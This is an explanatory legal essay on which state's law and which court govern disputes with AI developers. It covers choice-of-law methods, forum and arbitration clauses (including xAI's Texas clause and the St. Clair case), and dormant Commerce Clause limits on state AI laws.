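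Under California's variant, comparative impairment, a court asks which state's policy would suffer more if the other state's law applied. Colorado's legislature has specifically decided that developers should bear their share of liability. If courts ignored that rule whenever the employer was in another state, many Colorado residents would lose its benefit. Illinois would lose little, since its own rule could still bind the employer. Colorado law therefore seems most likely to govern the developer's liability, though a court might give more weight to Texas's decision not to allow private suits under its AI act.

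The most widely used method comes from the Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws (1971), and courts in Colorado, Illinois and Texas all follow it for torts. The court looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the parties and the event. It considers:

- where the injury happened;
- where the conduct that caused it happened;
- where the parties live or do business;
- where any relationship between them is centred.

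It then weighs these links in light of factors such as the states' policies and what the parties could reasonably expect. Michalski calls the method flexible but unpredictable, as the example shows. The injury is in Colorado, the conduct is split between Texas and Illinois, and the parties come from all three states. Because the job is in Illinois, Illinois law has a good chance of governing the claim against the employer.

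The claim against the developer is a closer question, but an Illinois precedent favours Colorado law. In *Townsend v. Sears* (2007), a riding mower injured a child in Michigan, and the family argued for Illinois law because Sears had made its design decisions at its Illinois headquarters. The Illinois Supreme Court applied Michigan law, relying on a strong presumption that the law of the place of injury governs. However, that case concerned a bodily injury, and it is harder to determine where the injury occurs when someone loses a job.

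| Method | Question for the court | Likely law on the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Place of injury | Where did the last event needed for liability happen? | Colorado |
| Interest analysis | Which states' policies are at stake? | The law of the state where she sues |
| Comparative impairment | Which state's policy would suffer more? | Probably Colorado |
| Most significant relationship | Which state has the most important links? | Colorado or Illinois |

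A few states also let judges consider which law is better, which gives them even more freedom. But a court that picks Colorado law must also apply that law's limits. If the developer does no business in Colorado, the rule on sharing fault does not apply to it, and the applicant would have to rely on Colorado's older discrimination law.

The developer would gain little by leaving Texas, because its location matters little under most of these methods. Hosting the model on servers in another state would probably change even less. The most important link is the applicant's home, which the employer could avoid by refusing applications from Colorado, though it would lose good candidates. Either company could also put its Colorado business into a separate subsidiary and argue that the company involved in this hire does no business in Colorado. That would be easy to set up, but a court might disregard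 the separation if the two companies acted as one.

### How much does the Constitution limit the choice?

The Constitution seldom prevents a court from applying its own state's law. In *Allstate Insurance v. Hague* (1981), a Wisconsin man had died in a motorcycle accident in his home state. But he had worked in Minnesota, his insurer did business there, and his widow later moved there. The Supreme Court let Minnesota apply its own law, which allowed her to collect three times as much insurance.

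In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Kansas courts had acted unconstitutionally by applying Kansas law to the claims of about 28,000 people owed gas royalties, when more than 99 percent of the leases had no apparent connection with the state. In the hiring example, Colorado and Illinois both have enough contact to apply their laws, and Texas probably has enough to apply its law to the developer's liability. California has no contact, so a California court could not apply California law just because the applicant sued there. The dormant Commerce Clause separately limits how far a state's statutes can reach.

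### Will the Third Restatement make the answer clearer?

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, is drafting a replacement for the 1971 restatement. Its members approved draft material on torts and contracts in 2023 and on other subjects in 2025, according to the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*. The Institute's council approved further sections, including some on the internal affairs of companies, according to The ALI Adviser's *January 2026 Council Meeting Update* (2026). In summer 2026, the Institute's *The ALI Reporter* (2026) still listed the restatement as a current project, alongside one on civil liability for AI.

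Lawyers can already cite the drafts of the Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws that the American Law Institute's members have approved, but no state has to follow them. The draft separates two questions that the Second Restatement tends to combine. A court first asks which states' laws cover the facts and then, if more than one does, which takes priority. This approach would give more weight to statutes that specify whom they protect, such as Colorado's.

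### Can terms of service choose a more lenient law?

The Denver applicant has no contract with the developer, so the developer's terms of service cannot affect her rights. People who use a chatbot or a social network have usually accepted such terms, and the terms usually specify which state's law applies.

Courts in many states test these clauses under section 187 of the Second Restatement, which the court also applied to the surrogacy contract in *Hodas*. If the parties could have settled an issue with an explicit term, such as a payment date, the law they chose governs it. Their chosen law normally governs other issues too, unless the chosen state has no real link to the deal or its law conflicts with another state's fundamental policy.

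The leading technology case concerned Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned uploaded photographs and suggested the names of people in them. Three Illinois users sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get informed consent before collecting face scans and lets individuals sue. Facebook's terms specified California law for "any claim that might arise between you and us". They also specified California courts, so the case moved from Illinois to a federal court in San Francisco, where Judge James Donato applied California's choice-of-law rules.

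Donato (2016), in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, found that the users had agreed to the clause, which they disputed. He had doubts about one user, who had only clicked a "Sign Up" button with a sentence about the terms below it, but an earlier appellate decision had accepted this practice. California also had a substantial relationship to the dispute because Facebook had its headquarters there.

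Donato still declined to enforce the clause. California had no comparable law at the time, so applying California law would have written the Illinois policy "out of existence", while California would lose little if Facebook had to follow Illinois law. Facebook argued that California had an interest in giving technology companies certainty by enforcing their clauses. Donato answered that every chosen state could claim the same interest, so accepting it as sufficient would leave the exception in section 187 with almost no effect. Facebook later settled the case for $650 million.

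California has since passed its own privacy law, which covers biometric data, but courts have still declined to enforce the clauses choosing California law. Courthouse News reports that another federal judge in California, Susan Illston, applied Illinois law in a suit over voice recordings despite Meta's California clause. In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois reached the same result in *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit over face filters in Meta's Messenger apps. Judge Rosenstengel pointed out that California's act protects only California residents and allows private suits only over data breaches. The Illinois families would therefore have lost their statutory protection under California law. DLA Piper's *Illinois Law Trumps Meta's California Choice of Law Provision* (2026) describes a growing consensus that companies cannot use boilerplate clauses to avoid the Illinois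 act.

A federal court in Texas departed from this consensus in *Baker v. Match Group* (2024), when it applied Texas's choice-of-law rules to another suit under the Illinois act. The court agreed that Illinois had a greater interest than Texas, but found that applying Texas law would not offend Illinois's fundamental policy. It reasoned that Texas's biometric law is not limited to Texans, so the Texas attorney general could act for everyone affected. Rosenstengel distinguished the case because California's law is not as broad. The Texas court's reasoning is weaker on enforcement, since the Illinois act gives individuals their own right to sue and the Texas law does not.

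Meta also argued that if users could have given up their Illinois rights by contract, they could do so by choosing California law, and the court need not consider Illinois policy. A 1996 federal appeals decision supports this reasoning. Rosenstengel followed later decisions that require courts to check the choice-of-law clause against Illinois policy, and left open whether people can waive their rights under the act. Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026) reports that in May she allowed Meta to ask the appeals court to review her ruling. If the appeals court accepted Meta's argument, choice-of-law clauses would become much more useful to AI companies.

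### What do AI companies' clauses achieve?

In 2025 the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all specified California law. X, the social network that offers the Grok chatbot, had switched to Texas law in November 2024. The California clauses are unlikely to be arbitrage, because California regulates AI more strictly than most states. The three companies probably chose California law mainly so that each could deal with one familiar body of law.

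Choice-of-law clauses may not extend a state's protections to users elsewhere, because choosing a state's law normally brings in that law's geographic limits. For example, California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots offered to users in California, so someone in Ohio who accepts a clause choosing California law probably does not gain SB 243's protection. X's clause could matter more to users, because Texas's AI act gives individuals no right to sue and X's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas courts, including the federal district court that decided *Baker*.

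A legislature can weaken such clauses by barring people from signing away their rights. California's privacy act voids any contract term that waives a consumer's rights under the act, which should protect the rights in the state's new rules on automated decisions. Meta's technical argument would also fail under such a provision, because the parties could not have settled the issue by contract.

Colorado's act has a narrower provision, which generally voids a contract that makes a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. The Texas company therefore could not use its licence to pass liability for its own discrimination to the Chicago employer. The act contains no similar provision for job applicants or tenants. This matters less for the duties that only the attorney general can enforce, because the attorney general has not agreed to any terms of service, but it could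 matter in private discrimination suits.

Companies have more freedom when they contract with each other. Much Shelist's *The Patchwork Problem* (2026) advises them to specify whether an AI system must comply with one state's law or with the strictest rule that applies. Such a term can settle which company pays for compliance work, but it cannot reduce either company's obligations to the Denver applicant.

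### How should courts treat a law their own state rejects?

Michalski argues that choice-of-law methods are poorly suited to disputes over public policy because their authors had ordinary private disputes in mind, such as car crashes and broken contracts. Even Joseph Story's influential nineteenth-century treatise omitted slavery, although courts had to decide whether to enforce contracts involving enslaved people. The article describes four ways in which judges and legislators could use the existing doctrine:

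- **Confront.** A court openly explains why the other state's law is unacceptable, so that voters see the conflict their choices have produced.
- **Deflect.** It reads the laws or policies narrowly enough to avoid a direct clash.
- **Obfuscate.** It hides the disagreement in technical language that few people will read.
- **Facilitate.** Courts and legislatures restrain themselves, and courts sometimes apply a law that their own state dislikes.

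Michalski thinks the last is the most important and the least likely. The biometric cases include examples of the first two. Donato confronted the conflict by holding that California law would offend Illinois policy "in the starkest way possible". The Texas court in *Baker* deflected it by treating enforcement by the Texas attorney general as an adequate substitute for private suits. The court avoided criticising either state's law, but its approach favoured the company because Illinois users could no longer sue under the Illinois act.

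AI hiring laws could present the same choice. A Texas court might have to decide whether to hold a Texas employer liable under Illinois law for an unintended discriminatory effect. Facilitation would mean applying the Illinois rule when the employer was hiring in Illinois, even if the judge preferred the Texas approach. It would also mean that Colorado interpreted its act cautiously when one of its residents applied for a job in another state.

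Under the Second Restatement, a court should follow its own state's statutes on choice of law, within constitutional limits. A legislature that wants its AI law to govern every case involving the state's residents can therefore say so in the statute, and the state's own courts would normally have to obey. Courts in other states would not have to, so where the applicant sues could matter even more.

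## How far can developers and claimants choose the court?

A claimant who picks a court also picks its choice-of-law method. This is true of federal courts too, because *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) requires them to use the method of the state where they sit.

A federal judge may also transfer a case to another federal district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. Under *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), the new court normally applies the first court's choice-of-law rules. Albert Ferens, who lost a hand to a harvester in Pennsylvania, missed that state's two-year deadline for an injury claim against John Deere. He therefore filed in Mississippi, which allowed six years, and then asked for a transfer to Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that Mississippi's deadline still applied.

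The rule changes if a contract names the court. *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013) requires federal judges to enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases, and the first court's choice-of-law rules no longer apply after the transfer. If a clause sends disputes to Texas, the court there therefore uses Texas's choice-of-law rules.

### Where can a claimant sue a developer?

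Claimants can always sue a developer in its home state. The leading case on when they can sue elsewhere is *Ford v. Montana* (2021), which arose after a woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State. The Supreme Court held that Montana courts still had personal jurisdiction over Ford, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. By the same reasoning, a company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Montana should expect suits there over harm to Montana users, even if it trained the model in California.

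The Denver job applicant has a harder case in Colorado against the Texas developer whose model ranked her. The developer sold the model only to an employer in Chicago, and *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) held that a defendant's link to a state must come from its own conduct, not just from the fact that the plaintiff lives there. She could probably sue both companies in Illinois, where the developer made the sale.

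A company's registration to do business in a state can give claimants another place to sue it. Most states require out-of-state companies to register, and Pennsylvania treats registration as consent to be sued there on any claim. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a Virginia man who blamed his cancer on railway work in Ohio and Virginia sued in Pennsylvania, and the Supreme Court allowed the suit by five votes to four. Justice Alito, whose vote was necessary to the majority, suggested that such laws might violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Few states have a rule like Pennsylvania's, so the ruling currently gives claimants only a few more places to sue.

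Online dealings matter more for AI. Brandon Briskin bought exercise clothes on his phone in California from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian payment company, and accused Shopify of secretly collecting his data. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let him sue there. Shopify allegedly knew that his device was in California, and the court did not require that Shopify treat Californians differently from anyone else. The Third Circuit had required more deliberate targeting of a state in *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), so whether claimants can sue an online company in their home state still depends on the region.

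Perplexity, an AI search company based in San Francisco, argued that New York lacked jurisdiction over a copyright and trademark suit filed against it there. In 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss or transfer the case.

### Clauses that name the court or require arbitration

Developers can narrow these options by contract, at least for people who use their products. The Supreme Court enforces forum clauses even in consumer contracts that nobody negotiates. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State had to sue in Florida over a fall on a ship because of a clause printed on her ticket.

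X's terms choose Texas law and require users to sue in northern Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The federal district there includes Fort Worth but not Bastrop, where X has its headquarters. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, has a similar clause. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a May 2026 version that covers "all disputes related to these Terms, the Service" and also permits suits in the state courts of two Texas counties.

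The law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that X was engaged in "a form of judge shopping". Fort Worth has few federal judges, so a litigant can predict fairly well who will hear the case. One of them, Reed O'Connor, has presided over two Musk-related suits and disclosed Tesla stock in 2023. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* argues that judges should still enforce the clause if X offers a plausible reason for it, such as having lawyers in Dallas, and that it would be "deeply corrosive" for judges to ignore forum clauses because they consider judges elsewhere biased.

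X has used its clause to move suits from California to Texas. In October 2025, a federal judge in California transferred an antitrust suit by Eliza Labs, which develops AI agents, after finding no "grave inconvenience" that would override the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The Northern District of California (2026), the federal trial court for San Francisco and San José, followed an earlier ruling for X and sent another user's suit to Texas, but that user had not opposed the transfer.

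xAI's own terms have fared worse because of how its screens displayed them. Austin Skaggs, a California resident, accused Grok of disclosing private information. Both sides agreed that the case belonged in Texas if Skaggs had accepted the terms, but in August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that he had not. The notice on the sign-up page was in small grey and white type, below a line for people who already had an account, which a new user would have no reason to read past. The notice on the chat page was at the bottom, separated from the query box by empty space. PPC Land reports that the ruling left both versions of xAI's terms unenforced against Skaggs.

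Arbitration clauses go further than forum clauses because they take the dispute out of court. They often include class-action waivers, and the Supreme Court upheld that combination in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Devin Rose, who sued xAI, says that his $30 subscription to SuperGrok renewed without clear warning and that xAI charged him for three more months. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $90, but a class action could combine the claims of every subscriber in the same position. In October 2026, a federal judge refused to send the case to arbitration, again because the notice on the sign-up page was too easy to miss, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports.

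Developers can easily correct this. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, suggests putting the notice above the sign-up buttons or, better, requiring a second click. A second click does not make every clause enforceable, though. Goldman also discusses an August 2026 decision by the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, about a website where tenants paid rent. Tenants had to tick a box accepting the terms, but the company could change them at any time without notice. The court held that this made the company's promise to arbitrate worthless under Maryland law and refused to enforce the clause.

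### Ashley St. Clair and the Texas clause

The best-known dispute over an AI company's forum clause involves Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. In January 2026, she sued xAI in a New York state court, alleging that Grok had created and posted nude images of her, some based on childhood photographs.

xAI responded the same day in two courts. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that it moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and sued her in the Northern District of Texas for breaking a promise to bring any lawsuit there. It asked for an unspecified sum of money. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never seen a defendant do this. The first step, called removal, lets a defendant take some state-court cases to federal court, usually because the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. xAI needed it because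 a state judge cannot transfer a case to a court in another state.

St. Clair objected that the suit had nothing to do with her use of Grok, since other people could have made the images even if she had never opened the program. xAI replied that she had accepted its terms, partly by asking Grok to take the images down. Belanger (2026) reports in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that xAI had updated those terms the day after she gave notice of her intent to sue. One of her messages to Grok, about a picture that showed her toddler's backpack, was "REMOVE IT!!!" Goldberg argued that a person in that position is acting under duress and that a distant trial could deprive her of her day in court.

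According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026), the New York federal judge asked within days of getting the case why it should not go to Texas. The judge also denied the plaintiff an emergency order against xAI, but told the company to explain why she should not get one later.

xAI won the transfer. St. Clair asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, for a writ of mandamus, a rarely granted order that could have undone it. In July, the trial judge refused to delay the move while that request was pending, finding that she had not shown it was likely to succeed, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

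Meanwhile xAI's own suit went to Judge O'Connor. St. Clair asked the Texas court in April to dismiss it as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI urged the court in August to let the suit proceed. None of these rulings settled whether xAI is liable for the images.

The transfer shows that a forum clause can affect a person whose injury came from other users' prompts, if that person is also a user. New York law could still apply to her claims, because she could argue under Texas's most-significant-relationship test that the injury happened in New York, but she now has to make that argument in a court that xAI chose.

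Four other people with similar complaints, including residents of Ohio, New Jersey and South Carolina, have kept their case in California. They brought a proposed class action against xAI in San José over sexualised images. xAI said that three of them had clicked "Got it" on a notice of X's new terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to later changes. The fourth plaintiff does not appear to use X. In September 2026, the court declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

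### What a developer gains by moving or by suing first

When a developer moves its headquarters, it changes where people can sue it over harm in other states. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), 592 people from other states tried to join Californians in a suit over a blood thinner. The Supreme Court held that California had no jurisdiction over the nonresidents' claims, because the company was neither incorporated nor headquartered there and they had not bought, taken or been harmed by the drug in the state. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Texas, it could raise the same objection to an Ohio family's suit in California. The court might still have jurisdiction if OpenAI's staff had designed the relevant feature in California. Californians harmed in the state could continue to sue there.

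Reincorporation helps most in disputes with shareholders. Tesla moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and in April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed several shareholder suits because Tesla's investors had made Texas the required venue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s DExit Move Pays Off in Elon Musk Case* (2026). A company's rules for its investors do not bind a user injured by an AI product.

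Developers can also sue first. xAI sued a South Carolina user in Texas, accusing the user of breaching its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In *X Corp. v. Apple*, the Northern District of Texas kept a suit brought by Musk's companies, though it questioned the suit's connection to Fort Worth.

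Federal courts in Texas do not have unlimited discretion to keep a case. X sued the advocacy group Media Matters in Texas, and the trial court refused the group's request to move the case to California. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Texas ordered the trial court to withdraw that refusal and reconsider the request (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

### What claimants gain by suing in the developer's home state

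Some families from other states have chosen to sue in California. In November 2025, seven claimants filed suits against OpenAI in California state courts over harm they blamed on ChatGPT. They included the families of a young man in Texas and a teenager in Georgia who had both died by suicide.

Suing OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters, removes any doubt about personal jurisdiction. It also makes the case harder to move to federal court, because a defendant sued in its home state's courts generally cannot remove a case on the ground that the parties are from different states. Large class actions are an exception, which gives families a reason to file separately. A clause requiring suits in California does not prevent a family from suing there. An arbitration clause could, but relatives who never accepted the terms can argue that it does not cover their own wrongful-death claims.

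Even if a claimant sues in California, the court may apply another state's law. A Texas family has reason to prefer California's rule on punitive damages, because Texas limits them in most cases and California generally sets no fixed limit. But in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), California's highest court applied Oklahoma's time limit to a California resident's asbestos claim because the exposure had happened in Oklahoma. OpenAI could similarly argue that Texas law governs a death in Texas.

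Claimants can sue in their home state. Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI's companion chatbots, sued the company in federal court in Florida in 2024. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in early 2026.

Developers' contracts restrict state attorneys general less than other claimants. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in a Kentucky court in January 2026. The company's terms of service could not send that case to arbitration, because the state never accepted them. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), when it let a federal agency sue an employer over a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement. A state also does not count as a citizen of any state, so a developer cannot remove such a suit to federal court merely because the developer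 is based elsewhere, and would need another ground, such as a claim under federal law. A developer may try to sue the state first in federal court, as xAI did in Colorado, but that requires a constitutional or other federal objection to the law.

### Who gains more?

Developers probably gain more in ordinary disputes with their users. One clause can cover millions of accounts, and a user who has lost $90 is unlikely to pursue the claim alone in Texas or in arbitration. X's victories in California support this view. xAI's losses to Skaggs and Rose are weaker evidence for claimants than they appear, because both depended on a page design that xAI can fix.

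Claimants gain more when the injury is serious or the victim never accepted the terms. They can choose between the developer's home state and, in many cases, their own, and lawyers will take a wrongful-death case without upfront payment. St. Clair's defeat is the main evidence against this, since her injury was serious and did not depend on her own use of Grok. Much of the litigation over AI forum clauses so far involves Musk's companies, which have fought unusually hard to have cases heard in Texas. Companies whose clauses name California's courts have less to gain from such a fight, because many claimants want to sue there anyway.

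## Does the Constitution limit a state's power over AI developers elsewhere?

A company that cannot avoid a state's AI law through a contract or a more favorable court can still argue that the Constitution forbids the state to regulate it. This argument usually rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, which the Supreme Court has inferred from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Judges ask whether the law discriminates against out-of-state businesses, imposes burdens that outweigh its benefits, or controls business done in other states.

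### The three tests

Discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the simplest ground for challenging a state law. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let local wineries ship wine to customers' homes on easier terms than out-of-state wineries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* (2026), a state can save such a law only by showing that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose.

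Most state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike, so this test threatens few of them. The exemption for health-care providers in Colorado's new act on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is vulnerable because it favours providers located in the state. If an outside telehealth company successfully challenged the exemption, the court would probably remove the distinction and leave the rest of the act in force.

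A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Lawyers call this test Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower that packed its cantaloupes just across the border in California to pack them in Arizona instead, so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court thought the state's interest in its farmers' reputation was too slight to justify that cost.

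The cases on extraterritorial control are harder to interpret. *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois statute that let a state official block a takeover bid, although most of the target company's shareholders lived elsewhere. The majority struck the statute down under *Pike*, and four Justices also objected that it directly regulated share sales that took place wholly outside the state. *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) concerned a Connecticut law that required brewers to affirm that their prices in the state were no higher than in neighbouring states, so a brewer that posted a price in Connecticut limited the discounts it could offer in Massachusetts. The Court struck down the requirement and told judges to consider what would happen if other states passed similar laws.

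### What the pork case changed

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of *Healy* that would have given AI companies an argument against almost any state law that changed how a laboratory in another state works. The case concerned California's ban on selling pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the cost of larger pens fell mostly on farmers who had no vote there.

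The Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct elsewhere. It said the laws in *Healy* and similar cases had protected local businesses from outside competition, while California's law did not. It also noted that in a national market, many ordinary state laws affect what people do in other states.

The industry also lost under Pike, but the Justices disagreed about why. Three of them (Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett) thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against farmers' costs. The other six would keep some form of balancing. Four of them, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the industry had described a substantial burden and would have let its case continue. Sotomayor and Kagan thought the burden too small. If those Justices held to their views, an AI company bringing a Pike claim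 would need to persuade only Sotomayor or Kagan that its burden was heavier than the pork industry's.

Roberts's opinion contains the passage most useful to AI developers. Packers sell the parts of each pig in many states, so California's rule, the industry said, would force changes even on farmers who did not want to sell there. Roberts treated this as a harm to the national market beyond the ordinary cost of obeying a law.

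### The split over drug prices

Lower courts have since disagreed about how much of the older doctrine survives. The clearest example is three suits by the Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic drug makers. In 2018, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, struck down Maryland's law against excessive drug prices because it regulated sales outside Maryland. Minnesota and Illinois later passed similar laws, and courts ruled on those after *Ross*.

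A Minnesota law limited price increases on generic drugs that eventually reached consumers in the state. Neither the manufacturers in the association that sued nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for charging a New Jersey distributor too much if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, Kobes (2025) concluded for the Eighth Circuit that the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The court read *Ross* as leaving the price-control cases in force, so a law that sets prices for out-of-state sales can be invalid even if it doesn't discriminate against anyone.

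That ruling is still in place. On August 1, 2025, the court declined to rehear the case in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons, so the law stayed paused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 review of the litigation listed no later step in the case.

Kendall (2025), a federal trial judge in Chicago, took the opposite view of Illinois's law in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, refusing to block it even for sales made in other states. As the Congressional Research Service summarises the reasoning, California's pork law regulated sales inside the state because of what farmers had done outside it, while Illinois regulated sales in other states because of their effects in Illinois. *Ross* had not decided whether a state may regulate outside sales for that reason. But Illinois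 did not favour its own businesses, and the judge read *Ross* as treating protectionism as the doctrine's main concern. The association's appeal to the Seventh Circuit was pending at the end of August 2026.

The Eighth Circuit's ruling gives AI developers limited help because no major state AI law sets prices. But Kobes also relied on *Edgar v. MITE*, which was not about prices, and an AI company could use that reasoning. For example, the Texas developer licensed its hiring model to a Chicago employer. If Colorado used its act to void a term in that licence shifting liability for discrimination, it would be regulating a transaction made wholly outside the state, much as Illinois did with the takeover bid in *MITE*. Colorado could answer that its act binds only companies doing business in Colorado.

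### Does one state's rule on training govern everyone?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that states should regulate only how people use AI and leave the development of AI models to Congress. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), by Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, makes a similar constitutional argument. Perault and Ramaswamy work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light state regulation.

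The argument is that a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, so if California dictates how to train models, people in Ohio get the model that California's legislature wanted, even though they had no vote in electing it. Most of the burden then falls outside California. A second state with a different rule could add to the burden, because no single model might satisfy both. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, but think that rules on building models are more likely to burden interstate commerce too heavily.

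*Ross* is a serious obstacle for developers, because the pork industry made nearly the same complaint and lost. A developer can argue that its burden is heavier, since a farmer can raise some pigs in large pens and others in small ones at extra cost, whereas a second frontier model might cost as much as the first. That difference could matter under *Pike*, where the size of the burden counts. It does little to revive the broader rule against extraterritorial effects, because the developer, like the farmer, can stop selling in California.

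The argument also assumes that a legal duty applies at the training stage, but many duties do not. Training sets a model's weights, but a developer controls much of what users experience through software that runs later, such as filters that check each request. A filter can look up a user's location before letting the model answer.

Courts once doubted that online companies could treat users differently by state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York blocked a state law against sending indecent material to children online, partly because a website's publisher could not keep New Yorkers out. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that geolocation has now made this possible. A company can cheaply estimate a user's location from an internet address or a phone's signals, and many already do so to sell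 advertising or enforce regional film rights. If a state regulates only what a service does for users inside the state, the company can comply there without changing its service elsewhere. Their paper mainly discusses social media laws, but the reasoning applies to any AI service that can vary its behaviour by user.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before a federal judge ruled in September 2026 on xAI's request to block HF 1606, the state's nudification ban. xAI is unlikely to have trained a new model to change the service in one state.

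Geolocation is sometimes wrong, though, and users can defeat it with a virtual private network. How much this matters depends on how the statute treats errors. Minnesota's ban imposes strict liability. According to xAI's complaint, as described in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), a company can be liable whether or not it knew about the image. A company facing up to $500,000 for each violation might therefore switch the function off nationwide. If a legislature excused reasonable errors about location, companies would have less reason to switch it off everywhere, and the law would be easier to defend.

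### Which AI laws are exposed?

The objection is strongest against a law that dictates what a model must learn or how a developer must train it. The current frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid this. They require developers to publish information, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits, all of which a developer could do without changing a model's weights.

Disclosure is as hard to confine to one state as training is. If California forces a developer to publish a trade secret, competitors in Texas can read it too. But the developer can usually write one document for every state, and the expense is small compared with the cost of the model. A Pike challenge would therefore depend on proof that the law exposes something valuable, which a claim for the taking of trade secrets also requires.

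The three frontier laws raise another difficulty under Pike, which weighs a law's burden against its *local* benefits. If an audit prevents a biological attack, people in every state benefit, and only a small share of them live in Illinois. Counting the burden nationally but the benefit only in Illinois would make the law harder to defend. The state could respond that even a small reduction in the risk of mass deaths among its own residents justifies the cost of a yearly audit for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. There is no obvious way to put a value on that reduction, and Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges should not attempt this kind of comparison.

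California's SB 53 has a separate weakness, because unlike New York's act it does not expressly require a link with the state. If a Texas developer trained a very large model and licensed it only to Texas hospitals, a California fine for failing to publish a safety report would come close to what the four Justices condemned in *MITE*. A California court could avoid the problem by interpreting the statute to require a link with California.

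Laws on local use are the safest from constitutional challenge. A chatbot operator can make the disclosures Utah requires only to consumers there. Rules on hiring and housing decisions are also mostly local, because an employer can give Colorado applicants an explanation and a human review without offering them to anyone else. Colorado's original act, SB 24-205, went further by putting a duty of care on developers. If a developer could have met that duty only by retraining its model, the change would have affected applicants in every state.

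### xAI's suits against California, Colorado and Minnesota

xAI has sued officials in all three states, and only the Colorado suit relied on the Commerce Clause.

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The suit brings claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. xAI argued, among other things, that the state was compelling it to speak and taking its trade secrets.

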